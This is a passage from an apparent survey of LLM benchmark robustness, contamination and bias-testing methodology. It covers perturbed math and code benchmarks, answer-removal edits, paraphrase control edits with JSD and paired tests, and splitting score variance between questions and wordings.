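| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
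| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |

New numbers lowered scores more than new names did. Adding the irrelevant clause lowered them the most, by over 65 points for Phi-3-mini. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause mostly didn't help. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models of the time imitated solutions from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

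### Whether the drops exceed chance

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that most of the drops after a change of names and numbers could be chance. The score on the new versions comes from 5,000 questions, but the original score comes from only 100. If a model's true accuracy is 88%, the standard error of its score on 100 questions is

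√(0.88 × 0.12 / 100) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

and chance alone can easily move the score by 6 points. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, which is within that range.

In their tests, only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Two of these four results look doubtful for another reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues report the same score on the new questions, 25.6%, for the base and instruction-trained versions of Gemma 7B, although these scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also have the same score on the new questions. If somebody copied these figures from one version to the other by mistake, the large changes for the base models are not real.

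Pooling the models gave weak evidence of a general decline. The losses from the irrelevant clause were significant for every model.

Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the original score as exact, which makes almost every drop significant. They later accepted that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. They argued that someone who understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever the names in it, so any variation is a sign of poor reasoning. That is a fair standard for robustness on a single problem, although even careful people sometimes slip. But it doesn't establish that average accuracy fell.

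### Whether larger numbers explain them

The templates also made the numbers larger. In the toy problem, the program draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so it could never generate the original problem with its 62 toys and 14 balls. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get three sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point gap is almost as large as the model's whole drop, but it comes from one template. For Llama 3 8B, the gap was under one point.

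Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested this explanation on all the templates with 20 open-weight models. They measured the size of the numbers in a question by adding up their logarithms:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n

For the original toy problem, γ is about 5.1. With 300 toys, 80 blocks, 60 animals and 40 rings, it is about 7.8. They then fitted

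log-odds of a correct answer = aₜ + b · V + c · γ

where V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and aₜ is the difficulty of template t. Giving each template its own difficulty matters because 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence.

Without the term for γ, the change of version had a significant effect on 8 of the 20 models. Chance alone would produce about one such result, so at least some models were probably affected. With γ included, the effect was no longer significant for 4 of the 8. This suggests that larger numbers explain part of the decline, but the new versions also tend to have larger numbers, so the two effects are hard to separate with only 100 original questions. With so few questions, the 12 models without a significant effect may also have lost a few points.

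Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered arithmetic and dismissed it. In the solutions that Gemma 2 9B wrote, 98.9% of the calculations were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. The difference looks negligible, but it grows over several steps. If a problem takes four calculations and the errors are independent, all four are right with probability

0.989⁴ ≈ 0.957 on GSM8K, and 0.983⁴ ≈ 0.934 on the new versions

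Arithmetic slips would then explain about 2 of the 8 points that Gemma 2 9B lost. This fits the findings of Długosz and colleagues, who could not attribute the model's decline to larger numbers and suspect that it relied on patterns from its training data. By contrast, the decline of Microsoft's Phi-2 disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the calculation, which suggests that weak arithmetic was the cause.

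### Newer models and irrelevant clauses

*GSM-Symbolic* describes models from 2024, and Długosz and colleagues tested no newer models and none larger than 30 billion parameters. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple, where Mirzadeh and most of his colleagues worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so Opus wrote new ones. These lowered scores by about as much as the originals had.

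GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and accepted only 117 of 945. One rejected clause says that a basketball player's three-point baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which plausibly changes the total. One accepted clause offers a discount for buying 50 or more anchors, but the buyer in the question buys fewer. On the accepted questions, the models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points, which could be due to chance.

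The rerun shows that many clauses written to be irrelevant are not, so a model that acts on them may be reading sensibly. It is weaker evidence that models ignore clauses that really are irrelevant, because a language model did the filtering. The kiwi clause is not very ambiguous, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi, but a model that would wrongly subtract the small kiwis might also label the clause ambiguous. The filter may therefore have kept the clauses that models find easy to ignore. People would have to judge the clauses to settle whether it did.

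In the tests by Golsefid on the same 100 problems, irrelevant sentences cost o4-mini almost nothing, which also suggests that stronger models cope well.

### When the old method stops working

A model could pass a test with new numbers by memorising the method instead of the answer. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests for this using 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. It includes two slightly edited versions of each problem. The simple edit changes the answer but not the method, while the hard edit makes the original method fail.

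Twelve doctoral students with strong backgrounds in mathematics wrote the edits and worked out the answers, and another annotator checked each one. The team also rechecked every problem on which o1-mini disagreed with the new gold answer.

In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three are picked at random. The probability that the three sit next to each other is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the first and second presenters must be neighbours, as must the second and third. The second presenter now has to sit in the middle, so 10 × 2 = 20 of the 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices work, and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as three people sitting together and answered 1/12.

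| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The strongest models handled the simple edits well, but all 18 models in the study lost points on the hard ones. Much of that loss is expected, because the hard versions were designed to require more advanced mathematics. The scores alone can't show how much of the loss comes from models applying an old method where it no longer works.

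MetaMath's drop after simple edits is more informative. MATH has a training set, which developers may use freely, and a test set. MetaMath fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems but rose slightly, from 5.2% to 7.8%, on the test problems. Memorising the training problems would produce that pattern, but harder questions would not. After hard edits, o1-mini lost no more on the training problems than on the test problems.

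Huang and colleagues read the models' solutions to the hard versions to see what went wrong. They attribute about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions, but these estimates come from only 20 errors.

Some individual cases are convincing. In one, the original problem asks for all integers n that satisfy an equation, and the hard version asks for only the smallest, which is 10. In 5 of 20 attempts at the hard version, o1-mini answered 10 and 13. It had solved the equation and then answered the original question, which was not in the prompt. The other 15 attempts were correct. Repeating the original answer outright was less common, accounting for under 10% of the errors on hard versions for all but three models. Those three were among the strongest.

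Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt as an example. This helped nearly all the models on the simple versions, where the original method still works. On the hard versions, large models solved some problems they had failed before but failed others they had solved, and most gained less than 5 points overall. The new failures may come from copying the solution in the prompt. But answers also vary between runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved the seating problem in half of 20 attempts. Running the models a second time without the example would show how many of the new failures were due to chance.

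### Removing the correct option

In multiple-choice tests, replacing the correct option with "none of the others" makes that the new answer, much as BOAT's answer removal does.

*None of the Others* (2025) applies this edit to MMLU and to a set of university entrance questions, in English and Spanish. Accuracy fell by 10% to 92.5%, depending on the model. Some reported scores are negative, including −0.48 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the scale must correct for guessing. A model that had lost its memorised answers and was guessing would score about 0, so a negative score means that the model chose "none of the others" less often than a random guesser would. It may have favoured a plausible wrong option or avoided "none" as an answer.

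The wording of the new option matters, which supports the second explanation. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) converted 300 GSM8K problems into questions with five options, the last of which was always correct. GPT-3.5 scored 16.7% when that option was "Something else" and 32.3% when it was "None of the above". Both versions require the same reasoning, so reasoning ability can't explain the difference. But with eleven options, the scores were almost the same (11.3% and 12.0%).

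Testers can check for a dislike of "none" by also offering it when the correct option is still present, as *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) does. A useful measure is then

P(replies "none" | correct option removed) − P(replies "none" | correct option present)

Suppose model A answers "none" on 40% of the questions whose correct option testers removed and on 1% of those that still have it, while model B does so on 80% and 41%. B scores twice as high as A on the edited questions, but the difference between the two rates is 39 points for both models. B may therefore just be more likely to answer "none", whether or not a correct option is present.

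Removing the correct option is difficult to do cleanly in medical exams. Their questions often ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, so the second-best option may become defensible once the best is gone, as in the question about the floating branch. Arithmetic problems don't have this difficulty because a wrong number is still wrong after the correct one is removed.

### New inputs for a program

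When a test question asks what a program outputs, testers can edit the question and run the code to get the new answer. In the CRUXEval benchmark, the model gets a short Python function and an input and has to predict the output. For example, if the function adds "a" to the end of a text, changing the input from "x9j" to "x9k" changes the answer from "x9ja" to "x9ka".

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) generated ten new inputs for each of 684 such programs. They report accuracy on single inputs and the share of programs for which a model predicted every output correctly.

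| Model | Original inputs | New inputs | Programs with every output right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 97.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 56.1 |

GPT-5.2 lost 19.5 points, while Gemini 3 Pro and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano held steady. The new inputs can't have been much harder in general, because the eleven open-weight models lost only 1.1 points on average. GPT-5.2's errors were concentrated in certain programs. If they had been spread evenly, it would have got all ten outputs right for only about 0.796¹⁰ ≈ 10% of the programs.

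Memorisation of the original answers would explain this pattern, but it doesn't easily explain another result. Spiess and colleagues also used a prompt that told the models to keep track of data types and to report an error if the program would crash. With this prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the new ones. The gap closed because the score on the original inputs fell by 23 points, although the programs and inputs had not changed. A model that had memorised the answers should usually still give them when the instructions change. In about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, GPT-5.2 now wrongly predicted an error. The remaining losses are unexplained.

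GPT-5.2 also scored about 76% when the researchers renamed the variables or rearranged the code without changing the output. Its 99% therefore depended on the exact original combination of prompt, program and input, which it may have memorised. The researchers used each provider's default settings, so some models may have reasoned more than others before answering, which might explain why GPT-5 Nano beat GPT-5.2. Repeating the test with fixed reasoning settings would help check this. Until then, the 19.5-point drop is good evidence that the original score was misleading, but not that GPT-5.2 in particular handles new inputs badly.

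Some new inputs made the programs crash, and the researchers tested these separately. With the original prompt, which does not mention errors, GPT-5.2 named the right error in 14.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 48.6%. When the prompt mentioned errors and included an example, they reached 80.6% and 98.2%. As with "none of the others", a model may fail because the prompt doesn't say that a new kind of answer is allowed.

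### Getting the new answer right at equal difficulty

The methods differ in how reliably they produce a correct new answer, and in how well they keep the difficulty the same.

| Edit | Source of the new gold answer | What can make it wrong | Difficulty of the new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers in a template | a formula | a missing condition | similar, if the numbers are no larger |
| Simple edit to a competition problem | an expert, with a second check | human error | similar |
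| Hard edit to a competition problem | an expert, with a second check | human error | higher by design |
| Correct option removed | the old answer key | a faulty key or a second defensible option | probably higher, and the answer is of an unfamiliar kind |
| New input for a program | running the program | almost nothing | similar on average |

Running a program gives the most reliable answers, but the new questions may be harder or easier than the originals. A new input can be longer or send the program through a loop more often. Across 14 models, average accuracy was 58.5% when the program made at most one decision, such as whether to repeat a loop, and 33.7% when it made more than 27. Testers could keep only the inputs that lead to about as many decisions as the original. For templates, they could draw numbers with as many digits as the originals, which would remove most of the dispute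 over *GSM-Symbolic*'s larger numbers.

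## Was it the edit? Comparison with harmless changes

Suppose a tester changes a patient's gender in a medical exam question where gender has no bearing on the diagnosis, and the model's diagnosis changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that this doesn't by itself show bias, because the model might have changed its answer after any edit at all.

The comparison used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, leaving out those in which gender matters clinically. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs) changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions when all the gendered words, such as "he" and "she", were swapped. It changed its answer on 14.1% when GPT-5.2 reworded part of one sentence and the gender stayed the same. The gap is about seven questions, and chance alone would produce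 one at least that large 27% of the time.

The result for a 70-billion-parameter model was less clear. It changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, and a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The larger model changed fewer answers overall than the smaller one, but gender itself may have had a slight effect on them.

### One edit, several changes

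Epidemiologists call an intervention a "compound treatment" if it can be carried out in many ways. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) gives the example of preventing obesity, which could mean dieting, exercise or surgery, each with its own effects on health. Yang and colleagues argue that every edit to a text is a compound treatment. A tester can change a patient's gender by replacing the pronouns or by stating the gender outright. Either way, the edit also changes which words appear, how common they are and how they relate to the rest of the sentence.

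To call the result "the effect of gender", the tester has to assume that these differences don't matter. This assumption is called treatment variation irrelevance. If Yᵢ(a, k) is the model's answer to question i when the patient's gender is a and the text expresses it in version k, the assumption is

Yᵢ(a, k) = Yᵢ(a, k′) for all versions k and k′

*Extending the sufficient component cause model* (Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell, 2012) gives the example of a trial that assigns people to cycle 30 miles a week. Some rides are flat and others hilly, but nobody records which. If some people lose weight only on the hills and others only on the flat, cycling has no single effect on them, and the trial's result depends on the routes they happened to take.

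This assumption is part of what epidemiologists call consistency. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes consistency partly as the absence of hidden versions of a treatment. *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* argues that consistency is a theorem rather than an assumption, and holds even when versions of a treatment have different side effects. The dispute makes little difference to testers of language models. Replacing "he" with "she" in a particular text has a well-defined effect, which the tester measures correctly, but it is a mistake to attribute the whole effect to gender. Estimates of a direct causal effect have the same problem when the tester replaces the whole story.

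A tester could define the edit so specifically that it has only one version, or repeat the experiment with many versions and check that the result holds. Yang and colleagues instead compare the edit with a harmless one.

### Writing a control edit of the same size

A control edit is a harmless change that serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial. Yang and colleagues mainly use paraphrases, because a tester can reword almost any prompt. Their procedure has five steps:

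1. Make the edit under study and measure the share of tokens it changes.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original, changing about the same share.
3. Give the model under test the original, the edited version and the paraphrase.
4. For each question, measure how far the answer moves from the original after each change.
5. Test whether the edit under study moves the answers further on average.

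In one example, a patient asks whether to worry about arms that sometimes hurt after a sneeze. The patient gives their age and gender as "28F", so swapping the gender changes one of the message's 58 tokens. The control also changes one token, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

The size of the control matters because models react more to larger paraphrases. When asked whether patients could look after themselves at home, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 6% of cases if a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% if the paraphrase altered 60%. When asked whether patients should visit a clinic, its rate rose from 5% to 13%. A control that rewrites half the text could therefore hide the real effect of a one-word edit, and a long edit could look more important than it is if the control changes only one word.

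GPT-5.2 had up to 50 attempts to match the size of each edit to within half a percentage point. It nearly always succeeded when the edit changed at most 20% of the tokens, but only 22% of the time for larger edits. When it failed, Yang and colleagues kept the closest attempt that did not exceed the target, so the control was too small. This makes it easier to find a difference between the edit under study and its control, so a finding of no difference is stronger evidence and a finding of a difference is weaker.

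Other researchers have used different controls. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) compares its harmful edits with paraphrases that change the same amount of text. When an edit replaces some of a text's sentences with machine-written ones, the control replaces them with sentences by other human writers. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) puts biographies through its rewriting process without making the change under study. The process alone made the biographies more predictable to a language model, so comparing only the originals with the edited versions would have mixed this side effect with the effect of the edit.

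### Measuring changes that flip no answer

The flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changes, misses any change in the model's confidence that leaves the most probable answer in place. Yang and colleagues therefore also use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares the probabilities of all the possible answers. If P is the set of probabilities before the edit, Q the set afterwards and M their average, then

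JSD(P, Q) = ½ · Σₖ P(k) · log₂(P(k)/M(k)) + ½ · Σₖ Q(k) · log₂(Q(k)/M(k))

where k runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if P and Q have no possible answer in common.

Suppose a model gives a 95% probability to "yes, the patient should visit a clinic", and this falls to 85% after a gender swap. The answer is still yes, so the flip rate records nothing. The averages are 90% for yes and 10% for no, and the divergence is

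½ · [0.95 · log₂(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 · log₂(0.05/0.10)] + ½ · [0.85 · log₂(0.85/0.90) + 0.15 · log₂(0.15/0.10)] ≈ 0.021

If a paraphrase of the same size lowers the probability of yes only to 93%, its divergence is about 0.001. The excess for this question is

Δᵢ = JSD(original, edited) − JSD(original, paraphrased) ≈ 0.021 − 0.001 = 0.020

The paired t-test asks whether the average excess is larger than chance would produce:

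t = mean(Δ) / (s/√n)

where s is the standard deviation of the excesses and n the number of questions. If four questions have excesses of 0.020, 0.004, −0.003 and 0.011, the mean is 0.008, s is about 0.0098, and t is about 1.6. With four questions, t would have to exceed about 2.35 to be significant at the 5% level, so this could be chance. The same mean and spread over 100 questions would give t ≈ 8.1, which is overwhelming evidence.

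Pairing helps because answers to some questions are unstable under any edit, and comparing the two edits on the same question removes much of this variation. For flip rates, Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap test, which also preserves the pairing. They resample the questions 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and count the samples in which the edit under study flips no more answers than the paraphrase.

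Researchers compared the measures by adding random shifts to real model outputs to simulate effects of known size. Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate usually missed. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), which studies whether models explain their answers faithfully, similarly reports that a test based on the distance between predictions picked up trends that an earlier measure had missed.

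### A medical study repeated with controls

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied how models and people respond to medical cases after edits that should not matter. Some edits swapped or removed the patient's gender. Others made the patient sound unsure, with phrases such as "kind of", or more expressive, with words such as "wow" and "really". Four models and 36 medical students answered three yes/no questions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they needed further resources such as a lab test. The researchers concluded that gender and style influenced the models more than the people.

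They had no paraphrase control, and their measure causes a separate problem. They used mutual information, which indicates how well the answers before an edit predict the answers after it:

MI = Σ p(a, b) · log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of cases with answer a before the edit and answer b after it, and p(a) and p(b) are the overall shares of those answers. Gourabathina and colleagues treat a higher value as a sign of more stable decisions. But the value also depends on how varied the answers are. A model that recommends further resources for 99 of 100 patients, and gives the same answers after the edit, scores 0.06. A person who recommends them for half of the patients and changes 10% of the answers, with equal numbers switching from yes to no and from no to yes, scores 0.37.

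The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended further resources. The lower mutual information for those two questions could therefore reflect these one-sided answers rather than any reaction to the edits.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 100 cases with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, adding a matched paraphrase for each edit. They ran 120 tests, covering four edits, three questions, two models and five measures. To limit false positives from so many tests, they divided the usual 5% threshold by 12, the number of tests for each model and measure. Only five results remained significant, all from the expressive style on the 8B model. That style flipped 17 percentage points more answers about managing at home than the paraphrase did. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on either model.

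The total of 120 overstates the evidence, because the five measures all describe the same model's responses to the same cases. The five significant results come from two of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. A hundred cases are also too few to detect small effects. If each edit flips about 10% of the answers independently, the flip rates would have to differ by about 11 points to pass the stricter threshold. JSD can detect smaller effects, but the tests could still have missed a modest effect of gender.

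The comparison is fairer for gender than for style. Of the 200 controls for the gender edits, 98% matched the target size. The style edits often rewrote more than half of the text, and harmless paraphrases of that size are hard to write. For the patient whose arms hurt after sneezing, the expressive version required 222 token changes, almost four times the length of the original message. After 50 attempts, the paraphrase had reached 142 changes. It had also made the casual message formal and added a question about whether to "consider this urgent". A model could reasonably respond to the paraphrase by recommending a clinic visit.

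Yang and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases can change the meaning and that this makes a real effect harder to detect. For large edits, controls that are too small create the opposite bias, and nobody knows which bias is stronger. The results for the two style edits are therefore less reliable than those for gender.

More recent clinical tests still use such edits. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) changes gender and tone in triage questions, and leaves out cases that mention pregnancy, hormones or gender-specific cancers so that a gender swap doesn't create an impossible patient. This screening helps keep the correct answer the same, but it can't show whether a paraphrase would have changed the model's answers as much.

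### Testing the test

A test that rarely finds an effect may be too strict. Yang and colleagues checked this by swapping the patient's gender and asking, "Is this patient male?" The 8B model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the 70B model in 96%. These rates were 84 and 96 percentage points higher, respectively, than after a paraphrase. They also kept the gender question but raised the patient's age by one year, which should not affect the answer. One of the five measures was barely significant for the 8B model, and none was significant for the 70B model.

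These checks show that the method detects a huge effect and mostly ignores a trivial one, but not how it handles effects in between. In simulations where the edit had no effect beyond the background noise, the tests gave a false alarm 4.3% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%.

### Effects that point in one direction

JSD measures the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose changing patients from male to female always lowers the log-odds of a referral by 0.3, while paraphrases raise them by 0.3 in half the cases and lower them by 0.3 in the rest. The changes are similar in size, so the paired test would find little or no excess, but women would still be less likely to get a referral. A tester who suspects a particular bias therefore needs a measure that keeps the sign of the change.

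Yang and colleagues used one on Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They selected 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, and asked two Qwen3 models which occupation each person had. For each biography, they subtracted the log-odds of "professor" for the paraphrased text from those for the gender-swapped text. They then fitted

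Δᵢ = β · dᵢ + errorᵢ

where Δᵢ is now this difference in log-odds, and dᵢ is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male. Because the two groups are equally large, the estimate of β is half the difference between their average values of Δ:

β = ½ · [mean Δ (swapped to female) − mean Δ (swapped to male)]

Anything that shifts all the swapped texts equally, such as slightly awkward wording, cancels out.

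The estimate was −0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model and −0.52 for the 8-billion-parameter model. A drop of 0.5 would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38% if a model were undecided, but the models rarely were, since the log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20. For the larger model, the gender swap therefore flipped only 0.7% more answers than the paraphrase did. Someone who looked only at flips might conclude that the model was unbiased. In a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the excess flip rate of the 8-billion-parameter model was no longer significant, while JSD and β still clearly showed an effect.

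This raises doubts about another result from Yang and colleagues, on DiscrimEval, a set of scenarios in which a model makes a yes/no decision about a person. They compared 14 descriptions of the person with a baseline description, a white 60-year-old man. For Llama 3.1 70B, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, about twice the size of the gender effect in the biographies. Yet none of the 14 effects was significant on either model when compared with the paraphrases, in tests that ignored whether the log-odds rose or fell.

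Yang and colleagues left out the regression because they compared each description with a single reference person instead of swapping descriptions both ways. But they could have compared the average signed shift after each description with the average after the paraphrases. If the paraphrases raised the log-odds about as often as they lowered them, a consistent shift of 1.00 could be distinguishable from the effect of paraphrasing. The published result doesn't rule out a consistent preference.

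Signed measures need a control too, because paraphrases can also push answers in one direction. Yang and colleagues repeated a study of racial bias in which the old model GPT-2 Large decided whether to give patients pain treatment. Changing the patient's race or gender significantly shifted the average probability of refusal in 5 of 28 comparisons, after correction for the number of tests, while paraphrasing did so in 18. In a separate regression on the same 50 cases, neither GPT-2 Large nor either of two Qwen3 models showed a significant bias against Black or Asian patients when the paraphrases served as the control.

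A model isn't necessarily safe to use just because an edit changes its answers about as often as paraphrasing does. If changing the patient's gender flips 14.9% of diagnoses and rewording the question flips 14.1%, the model may not be biased against women or men, but its diagnoses depend far too much on irrelevant details.

### Why repeating the same question is not enough

A tester can measure the randomness in a model's answers by asking the same question several times. Any effect larger than that randomness may seem to come from the edit.

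Yang and colleagues tried this with the MedPerturb cases, collecting ten answers to each original question and ten to each edited version. If an edit made no difference, it would not matter which ten answers belonged to which version. So they shuffled each case's 20 answers between the two versions 10,000 times and checked how often the average difference across all cases was as large as the real one.

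In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had a larger effect than the randomness from repeating the question could explain. But in 12 of those 14, the effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase. Repeating a question can't show how the model reacts to a change of wording, and a paraphrase could produce more variation than repetition does, even with no change of gender or style.

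An edit's effect is also more likely to be significant when a model's answers vary less by chance. For the question about managing at home, swapping the gender changed the answers of both Llama models by almost the same amount. The change was significant only for the 70B model, whose answers varied less than half as much by chance as the other model's. At a temperature of 0, almost any change in an answer would count as an effect of the edit.

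The figure of 12 out of 14 partly reflects differences between the two tests. The repetition test used ten sampled answers to detect any difference between the two versions. The paraphrase test used token probabilities or a majority vote over three answers to determine whether one change was larger than another, which is harder to establish. Yang and colleagues don't try to separate the effect of these differences from the effect of the control itself.

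When a company doesn't provide token probabilities, as with Claude, testers can still estimate the probability of a "yes" by asking the question repeatedly and counting the share of "yes" answers. This takes many samples, since a fall from 95% to 85% changes only one answer in ten on average. For essays and other open-ended replies, testers need a different measure, because the probability of the next token captures little of the answer.

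Yang and colleagues tested only open-weight models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025. The larger models were usually steadier, so newer and stronger models may react less to paraphrases. A smaller effect of gender or style could then be distinguished from the effect of paraphrasing.

### Controls for the BOAT edits

Chen and colleagues had no control edits, so they can't tell how much of a loss comes from the feature they meant to change.

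General sensitivity to wording probably doesn't explain the largest losses, such as GPT-4o's 15-point drop on MMLU, because it would change some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and these changes would largely cancel out. But Qwen2.5-7B's losses after option shuffling and label replacement were slight, and a harmless change of layout might have lowered its score as much.

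Paraphrases are a poor control for most BOAT edits, which change the order, format or instructions rather than the wording. A better control would make a similar change but leave out the feature under study. The table suggests a control for each edit.

| BOAT edit | Possible control | What the comparison would isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Option shuffling | Move three wrong options and leave the correct one in place; in the test version, move the correct one and two wrong ones | the new position of the correct option |
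| Label replacement | Keep the letters but change the punctuation, from "A." to "(A)" | the loss of the usual letters |
| Distractor hint | Add an instruction of the same length that offers no new reply | the option to reply N |
| Distractor question | Add the same second question, but say which question to answer | having to work out which question the options belong to |
| Answer removal | Keep the hint and replace a wrong option instead | the absence of the correct option |
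| Binary transformation | Show the same four statements, but ask which one is true | having to judge each statement separately |
| Question jitter | Keep the original numbers and propose a wrong answer | the conflict with a memorised answer |
| Answer jitter | Offer wrong options that are far from the correct result | the closeness of the wrong options |

BOAT edits the five solved examples along with the question, so the controls also need solved examples in the matching format. Otherwise the comparison would include the effect of different examples. Even then, some controls may not be neutral. For instance, an instruction to read every option carefully might improve the answers.

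For answer removal, testers should compare accuracy instead of flip rates, because the model should change its answer when the correct option disappears. The program already produces the control, because it sometimes replaces only wrong options. Chen and colleagues could use their existing results to separate these questions from the ones that lost the correct option.

For question jitter, a control can help separate memorised answers from weak arithmetic. Suppose the edited problem has Mark plant 14 trees instead of 13 and proposes the old total of 25. The control would keep 13 trees and propose 24. Both proposals are one too low, so the correct reply is "false" each time, and the arithmetic is about equally hard. A model that has memorised 25 would tend to accept the first proposal and reject the second, while one that does the addition should do about equally well on both.

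## How much of a score depends on wording and test settings

A control edit shows whether one change to a question matters more than a harmless change of the same size. Leaderboard readers worry more broadly about how much the scores would have changed if the testers had worded every question differently or chosen other settings. Testers can estimate this by asking each question in many versions and working out how much of the variation in the results comes from the questions and how much from the versions.

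### Splitting the variation

Romanou and colleagues, whose *Brittlebench* project at Meta covers eight main models, put a model's results in a table with a row for each question and a column for each edit. The edits should all preserve the answer. A cell is 1 if the model answered that version correctly and 0 if it did not. Here is a small invented example:

| | Typing errors | Extra spaces | Quotation marks | Paraphrase | Share right |
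|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model is right in 10 of 16 cells, so its accuracy is 0.625. The variance of a set of ones and zeros is the share of ones times the share of zeros, here 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. If Y is the result in a cell, D the question and P the edit, this variance splits into two parts:

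Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

E_P[Y | D] is the share of versions of a question that the model gets right, as in the last column of the table. Its variance across questions measures how much they differ in difficulty for this model:

(1² + 1² + 0.5² + 0²)/4 − 0.625² = 0.172

The other part is the average variance within a question, which measures instability. Only question 3 contributes, with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25:

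(0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0)/4 = 0.0625

The brittleness share is the instability divided by the total variance, or 0.0625/0.234 ≈ 27%. For a model tested on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues calculate a single share by dividing the sum of the instabilities by the sum of the total variances.

The share can mislead when models differ in ability. Suppose the model improves and now gets every version of question 4 right. Its accuracy rises to 0.875 and the total variance falls to 0.109, but the instability is still 0.0625. The brittleness share therefore rises to 57%, even though the answers are as stable as before. Reports should give the instability as well as the share. Doubling the instability gives the chance that two randomly drawn versions of a random question have different results, which is 12.5% here if the same version can be drawn twice.

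On MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the edits accounted for over half of the variance. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now know these subjects about equally well, so they differ mainly in robustness to wording. Guessing could also explain the result on GPQA. A model that picks one of four options at random for every version has the same 25% chance of being right on each question, so nearly all of its variance comes from differences between versions of the same question.

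### One run per version

The formula counts every difference between versions as an effect of the edits. But question 3 could be one on which the model guesses and is right half the time however the tester words it. Separating the two explanations requires a further term:

Var(Y) = question difficulty + effect of the edits + randomness between runs

Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so the share attributed to the edits includes any randomness between runs. They therefore describe that share as an upper bound. They expected the randomness to be small at a temperature of 0, the setting they used for Claude Opus 4.5. However, *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that differences in hardware and numerical calculation can change a model's output even at that temperature.

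Random variation between runs can be large. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines the language model that judges responses in the benchmark Arena-Hard. Running the same judge again on the same responses moved the total score by about a point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes. Asking the judge for only a label changed a further 28.2% of the outcomes and lowered the total by 4.09 points. Telling it to put accuracy first changed a further 6.7% and left the total about the same. Judging responses is more open-ended than picking an option, so multiple-choice answers may vary less.

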